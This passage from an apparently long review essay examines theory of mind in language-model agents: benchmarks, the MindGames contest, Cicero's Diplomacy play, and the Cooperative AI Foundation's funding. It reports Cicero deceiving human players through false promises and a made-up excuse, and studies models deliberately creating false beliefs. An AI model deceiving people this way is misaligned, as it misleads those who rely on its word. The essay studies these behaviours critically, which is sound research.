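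Every model did better on the belief questions in the hard set than on those in the standard set, but the hard set's questions may have been easier. The size of the gap on the hard tasks therefore depends partly on how the designers selected them, and it doesn't estimate how often these models would fail at an ordinary shared task.

The main results also seem to cover only 40 of the 150 tasks in each of *EnactToM*'s two sets, 22 of them cooperative and 18 mixed-motive. The overall success rates for three runs are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, or one task in 40, and the margins of error match 120 attempts. One more task solved in all three runs would have raised a model's score from zero to 2.5 per cent.

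The mixed-motive tasks raise another problem. In one, the shared goal required an open fridge while one agent's private goal required a closed one. The agent announced that it would close the fridge, then did so. The paper treats this as a failure to anticipate how its teammates would react, but the agent was also following its instructions. No human teams were tested, so we don't know how many of these tasks people could complete with so few messages. The planner used to check that each task has a solution can see every agent's private information.

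### Competitions and newer models

A contest can avoid some of these problems, because the entrants themselves supply the partners. *The MindGames Challenge*, a competition at NeurIPS 2025, set out to test and advance what its organisers called the "cooperative intelligence" of language-model agents. The phrase is also the agenda's, though that alone doesn't show where the idea came from. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), the organisers' and participants' report on the results, 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games:

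- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields
- the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma
- Codenames, in which one player gives clues that should lead a teammate to the right words and away from the wrong ones
- Secret Mafia, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly working against the group.

These games reward action directly, but a ranking can't show why an agent won. In Secret Mafia, many agents made errors that ended their part in the game, so an agent could rise in the rankings by avoiding such errors. According to the report, this rewarded reliability as much as strategy. A measure of regret would have a similar weakness, because an agent that can't follow the rules loses points whatever it understands about its partners. It therefore helps to measure prediction and action separately, as Riemer and colleagues did.

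As late as October 2026, the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reported that models don't always act in line with their own verbal predictions of others' mental states. That conclusion rests mostly on studies of older models, though, and the newest OpenAI model in the studies described so far is GPT-5.4. The best evidence on newer models comes from research with other aims. Chirra and colleagues' coding agents, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded functionally with unfamiliar partners. But nobody asked them to predict a partner's moves, so their results don't show whether newer models now consistently act on what they predict.

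The models Zhang and Sarkar tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did badly in some games when they had to infer an opponent's reasoning from its past moves. This failure differs from Llama-2's at rock-paper-scissors because these models may not have made the right prediction in the first place.

### Do better scores help users?

If models fail to use their theory of mind, raising their scores on theory-of-mind tests may not make them more useful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested four methods designed to raise those scores:

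- a prompt that asks the model to anticipate what the user will need next and reflect on it
- a prompt that asks the model to work out what the user knows before answering
- fine-tuning on ExploreToM's stories, rewritten in the first person
- reinforcement learning on similar stories.

They applied all four to Llama 3.1 8B and the first three to GPT-4o, then tested the models in conversations. Some had a definite goal, such as solving a maths or physics problem, writing code or editing a document. Others were for emotional support.

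None of the methods significantly improved performance on the goal-oriented tasks. On a set of questions about maths, physics and morality, GPT-4o scored 83.2 per cent on its own and between 82.6 and 83.4 per cent with the three methods. Llama's physics score fell by a statistically significant 6.6 points after fine-tuning on stories.

This result is limited evidence for two reasons. First, most of the methods barely improved the theory-of-mind scores either, so there was little improvement to carry over. On a first-person version of Hi-ToM, the three methods raised GPT-4o's score from 49 per cent to between 51 and 52 per cent. Reinforcement learning is the fairest test, because it raised Llama's score on a first-person version of ToMi from 61 to 81 per cent, but it produced no significant gain on the goal-oriented tasks. Second, a maths problem with one right answer may require little reasoning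 about the user's beliefs. A task in which the user has misunderstood the question, or wants something they haven't said, would be a better test.

The methods helped more with emotional support. When someone says they took photos at an art gallery, a standard model might just offer to answer questions, while a model using one of the two prompts tries to work out what the person wants to talk about. On one benchmark, both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but statistically significant gain. Reinforcement learning improved Llama's scores for listening and empathy on both benchmarks, but lowered its score for ethical conduct by 0.35 points on one and 0.40 on the other.

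Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to hold a three-round conversation about a personal difficulty, such as academic pressure or a crisis at work. In each round, participants ranked replies from the original model and its modified versions without knowing which was which. They showed no significant preference for any version of either model (*p* = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). The researchers suggest that the differences were too small for people to notice, and that participants wanted different things from the conversation. If participants did want different things, a method that changes the model's behaviour in the same way for every user could not have pleased them all.

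## Does better understanding of others produce cooperation or exploitation?

Whether an agent uses its knowledge of its partners to help them or to exploit them seems to depend mostly on its goals and on the game it is playing. The fullest early test was Cicero, a program Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Cicero modelled human players whose interests partly conflicted with its own, negotiated with them in English, and chose its moves based on its predictions of theirs.

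### How Cicero predicted people

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once. A player's unit can support another player's attack, so everyone needs allies, but no promise is binding.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team's earlier program, which learned through self-play, was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly in games with several people because its habits didn't match what human allies expected. The team therefore trained Cicero on records of 125,261 human games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages.

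1. A model trained to imitate people estimates what each player will do, given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero.
2. A planning algorithm shifts these estimates towards moves that would benefit the player concerned.
3. Cicero picks the move that does best against the predictions, with a slight preference for moves that fit what it has said.
4. For the player it is about to write to, it picks the move that would help Cicero most, out of those the player is likely to make. The two moves together are the message's "intent".
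5. A language model writes a message to match the intent. Filters then discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's prospects, for example by warning an enemy of an attack.

Cicero updates its plan every time it sends or receives a message.

The second step assumes that people want to do well but don't stray far from their habits. It makes the probability of a move proportional to τ × exp(*Q*/λ), where τ is the imitation model's estimate of that probability, *Q* is the move's value to the player given what everyone else is likely to do, and λ is the strength of habit. Suppose England has promised to retreat, and the imitation model gives an 80 per cent chance of a retreat and a 20 per cent chance of an attack. If attacking is worth λ more to England than retreating, the predicted chance of an attack rises to 40 per cent. If it is worth 3λ more, the chance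 rises to 83 per cent. The algorithm repeats the calculation for all the players, because the value of each player's moves depends on what the others do.

Cicero gives a promise less weight when the other player would gain by breaking it, so it needs no separate lie detector. In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts with 85 per cent confidence that England will retreat, and begins to pull back. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and stays ready for one. If England accepts on condition that Cicero leave two territories empty, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

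The program also keeps track of who has heard what. When it plans a joint attack with an ally, it predicts the victim's move from its conversation with the victim, who doesn't know about the plan. False-belief tests also require separating one's own knowledge from someone else's.

### What the 40 games showed

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. The researchers hadn't told them they were playing a machine. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game.

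Cicero handled unfamiliar humans in a mixed-motive game and acted on its model of them. But we can't tell from the results whether it improved the joint outcome. Cicero's average plus six times its opponents' average comes to about 100 per cent, so Cicero could gain only at the others' expense. Two players in Diplomacy can both benefit from an alliance, but only if the other five do worse.

Cicero is only loosely linked to the Cooperative AI agenda. Bakhtin and colleagues cite the *Nature* commentary by several of the people who wrote the agenda among works that treat Diplomacy as a benchmark, but they also cite a Diplomacy program from 1988. Noam Brown, who helped build Cicero, now advises the Cooperative AI Foundation.

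### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They trained its intent-labelling model only on exchanges that seemed truthful, and Cicero's messages reflected the move it planned to make at the time. This design keeps Cicero's messages consistent with its plan when it sends them, but does much less to keep its later moves consistent with those messages. If the plan changes, Cicero can break a promise that matched its earlier plan.

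In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) found behaviour in Cicero's game transcripts that a change of plan doesn't explain. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend it if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack. In another case, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and, when asked why, said it had expected Russia to betray it first. After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

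Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some goal other than telling the truth. The promise to England fits this definition, though perhaps not because Cicero planned to mislead. Cicero's intents list moves for two players, so they seem unable to represent a promise that depends on what a third player does. In a test, the filter meant to catch messages that contradicted Cicero's plan also missed about a third of them. The effect on England was the same whatever the cause. The girlfriend excuse looks more like an imitation of the human messages in the training data than a strategy. These are selected examples, so they show that Cicero could deceive people but not how often it did.

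Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero and knew that a machine was taking part. People entered their planned moves before each negotiation, so the researchers could count a suggestion as persuasive if the player who received it made the suggested move and hadn't already planned it. Software compared the promises in messages with the moves that followed.

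| | Cicero to humans | Humans to Cicero | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged as broken promises | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | | 7.1% |

By this count, Cicero broke promises about half as often as people did with each other, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions are unreliable, since they caught only five of the 45 lies that other humans told them. The count of broken promises is also unreliable, because about half of the messages the software flagged were false alarms and it could detect only promises about particular moves. It would miss a false offer of an alliance, so Wongkamjan and colleagues' figures don't contradict Park and colleagues' examples.

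Cicero won 20 of the 24 games despite persuading people only half as often as they persuaded each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. Copies using the best form of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count towards winning) than copies sending random messages from old games, and this difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 more centres. The researchers conclude that Cicero wins by strategy more than by communication.

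Cicero's strategy rests on predictions of human moves, and the failure of Meta's earlier self-play program suggests that these predictions helped it win. Talking contributed little, at least between copies of Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their program modelled only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it would affect a relationship over the whole game. It therefore could not plan for the long-term value of being trusted.

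### Does theory of mind change how models bargain?

Cicero's results don't isolate the effect of theory of mind, because nobody tested a version without its predictions of other players. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, varied theory of mind in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In their version, players had up to five rounds to agree and got nothing if they failed.

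The researchers told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. They also varied how it reasoned before each move:

- no reasoning
- ordinary step-by-step reasoning
- thinking about its own beliefs, desires and intentions
- thinking about the other player's
- thinking about both.

Six models each played 450 games against themselves: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

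Yadav and colleagues report that theory of mind brought the models closer to human norms, but those norms depended on the player's instructions. For example, the norm for a greedy proposer was to claim at least 70 per cent of the money, so a greedy model could score better by taking more from its partner. The study therefore measures how well models play a role, not how well they cooperate.

Even by that measure, the effect is doubtful. Proposers came 0.16 points closer to the norm with theory-of-mind reasoning than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but they also came 0.14 points closer with no reasoning at all. Theory of mind had a clearer advantage over no reasoning when players accepted offers. However, when the researchers repeated the analysis allowing for similarities between games, most of the effects of the reasoning methods did not hold up.

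The instructions had a much more obvious effect. Proposers told to be greedy opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, and those told to be fair opened with a fair one in 848 of 900. The greedy proposers still got only 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues suspect this is because models are trained to be cooperative.

The six-party negotiation over a sports facility is better evidence that understanding can help everyone, because inferring the other parties' preferences made agreement more likely. But every party needed a deal that met its minimum, so it helped to know what the others wanted. In the ultimatum game, any accepted split gives the players $10 between them, and even pairs of greedy players agreed about 94 per cent of the time, so better understanding could add little to their joint gain.

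### When more reasoning means less cooperation

More capable reasoning has sometimes led to worse outcomes in social dilemmas. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each, and every token put in a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 16. If one keeps its tokens while the others contribute everything, it gets 10 + 12 = 22 and they get 12 each. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10.

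*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested language models on public goods games. GPT-4o cooperated less when the experimenters prompted it to reason through more steps. In six games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning models consistently cooperated less than other models.

Three of the six games measured whether models would punish selfish players, which can help a group keep cooperating. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less, but the pattern was less consistent for other companies' models. In another experiment, groups of four models played the public goods game repeatedly. Groups with more reasoning models earned less in total, partly because the other models also began to cooperate less.

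The title comes from the similar idea that people give spontaneously and become greedier when they deliberate. Dafoe and colleagues had cited evidence of this kind in the agenda, alongside their example of players who never cooperate because they reason backwards from a known last round.

These experiments vary how much a model reasons, though, not how well it understands others. In a public goods game played once, a player earns more by keeping its tokens whatever the others do, so it doesn't need to predict them. A model that works this out has understood its own payoffs better. But in repeated games, an agent may gain by cooperating if it expects the others to respond.

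In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Weis and colleagues, telling learning agents what kind of partner they faced led them to defect, because they no longer had to adapt to each other. Whether understanding a partner leads to cooperation can therefore depend on how an agent acquires that understanding.

### Ability and willingness

The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). A model may cooperate because it lacks the ability to exploit its partner, or it may understand its partner well enough to exploit it and still not do so. Most of the experiments above measure a mixture of capability and propensity.

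*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) isolated models' ability to influence beliefs. It asked them to arrange events so that a character would come to believe something, rather than to say what the character believed. A model could move objects and send characters into or out of rooms, but it couldn't persuade them by talking. Some goals required a character to believe something true, others something false, and some concerned one character's belief about another's. Each of 120 goals appeared in five settings, such as a hospital and a hotel, making 600 tasks. The models also answered ordinary questions about stories in which the same goals had been achieved.

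The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. To pass the question version, a model had to answer every question about the story correctly.

| Model | Answered the questions | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
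| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |

Three of the six models were much better at answering questions than at completing the task, the usual gap between literal and functional theory of mind. GPT-5 showed no such gap, and in 74 cases it completed the task after failing the matching questions. It was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, though its success varied more across settings than theirs did. All six models are old by late 2026.

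Models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive sign. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of those with a true one, though the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. The difference reflects the difficulty of the task rather than a reluctance to deceive. People also found false beliefs harder to create, because misleading someone means withholding evidence as well as providing it.

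The tasks were also easier than manipulating real people, since the characters went wherever the model sent them and never became suspicious. Because the researchers chose the goals, the results don't show whether any model would mislead someone on its own initiative. Cicero's makers had raised that possibility, and *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (2024) repeats their warning that a program like Cicero could learn to steer the person it is talking to towards some goal.

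### The foundation's answer

The same understanding of others can support cooperation or deception, so the Cooperative AI Foundation aims for "differential progress". This means advancing capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments faster than capabilities that people or machines could also use to do harm. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for this approach in March 2022, at a seminar in the foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series. They said the foundation could tell whether it was succeeding only if it could rigorously define and measure cooperative intelligence.

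The foundation's grants up to 2024 and its later awards up to July 2025 include several projects on understanding others, and some on the harm that such understanding might do.

| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge whether someone meant to help or hinder |
| Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Testing how language models negotiate, deceive and model others |
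| New York University | $150,974 | Learning a new team's norms and preferences quickly |
| Uppsala | 639,830 kronor | Measuring capabilities that enable coercion |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How models acquire goals such as spite |

The foundation's stated priorities have moved further than its grants. Its two top priorities for 2025 both begin with the words "Understanding and Evaluating", but this refers to researchers understanding AI systems, not to AI systems understanding others. In June 2026, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced a joint fund for research on large populations of AI agents that belong to different owners. It has four priority areas:

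- realistic test environments
- the science of agent networks
- infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitments
- oversight and control.

None of these is about how one agent models another's mind. The full call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists the 2020 agenda among the earlier work it builds on but emphasises risks that arise from whole systems of agents. The call comes from five organisations, so it doesn't represent the foundation's entire programme, and the foundation hosted a talk on cooperation through Bayesian theory of mind as recently as October 2025.

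### Can anyone tell helpful understanding from harmful?

*Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, describes theory of mind as a dual-use capability, meaning one with both harmless and harmful uses, and says the same of essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others. The foundation acknowledges that the question of what differential progress would look like in this field "does not yet have a clear answer". It advises researchers to weigh the risks whenever they choose a project or decide whether to publish, and to consult colleagues who work on safety.

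The foundation's definition suggests a test in which researchers give a capability to agents with different motives, put them in many games, and add up everyone's payoffs. Theory of mind would get mixed results. In the agenda's assurance game, Row's knowledge of what Column wants leaves both better off. In Diplomacy, understanding the other players can't raise the total payoff. When Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one language model to shape another's learning, the same method exploited the partner or helped it, depending on what the shaper stood to gain. The overall result would therefore depend heavily on which games and motives the researchers included, and they would have to guess which ones AI systems will encounter in practice.

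The distinction is easier to apply to projects than to capabilities. A study of how models acquire spiteful goals addresses willingness, and is unlikely to make any model better at reading people. Work that measures a dangerous capability is harder to classify. Developers can use Slater and colleagues' tasks to find out whether a model can mislead people, but the code is public, so someone could also use the tasks to train a model to do it better.

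One reply is that these capabilities will arrive anyway. A forum post, *Three things that confused me as a beginner*, argues that others are already developing them outside cooperative AI, and that the field should study them and try to steer their use. The language models in Slater and colleagues' study support the first claim, since they are general-purpose products that companies didn't build for cooperation research. If others will develop these capabilities anyway, a small funder that declines to support work on theory of mind will hardly slow it down. It may have more influence by paying for work that companies have less reason to do, such as studying what leads a model that understands people to cooperate with them.
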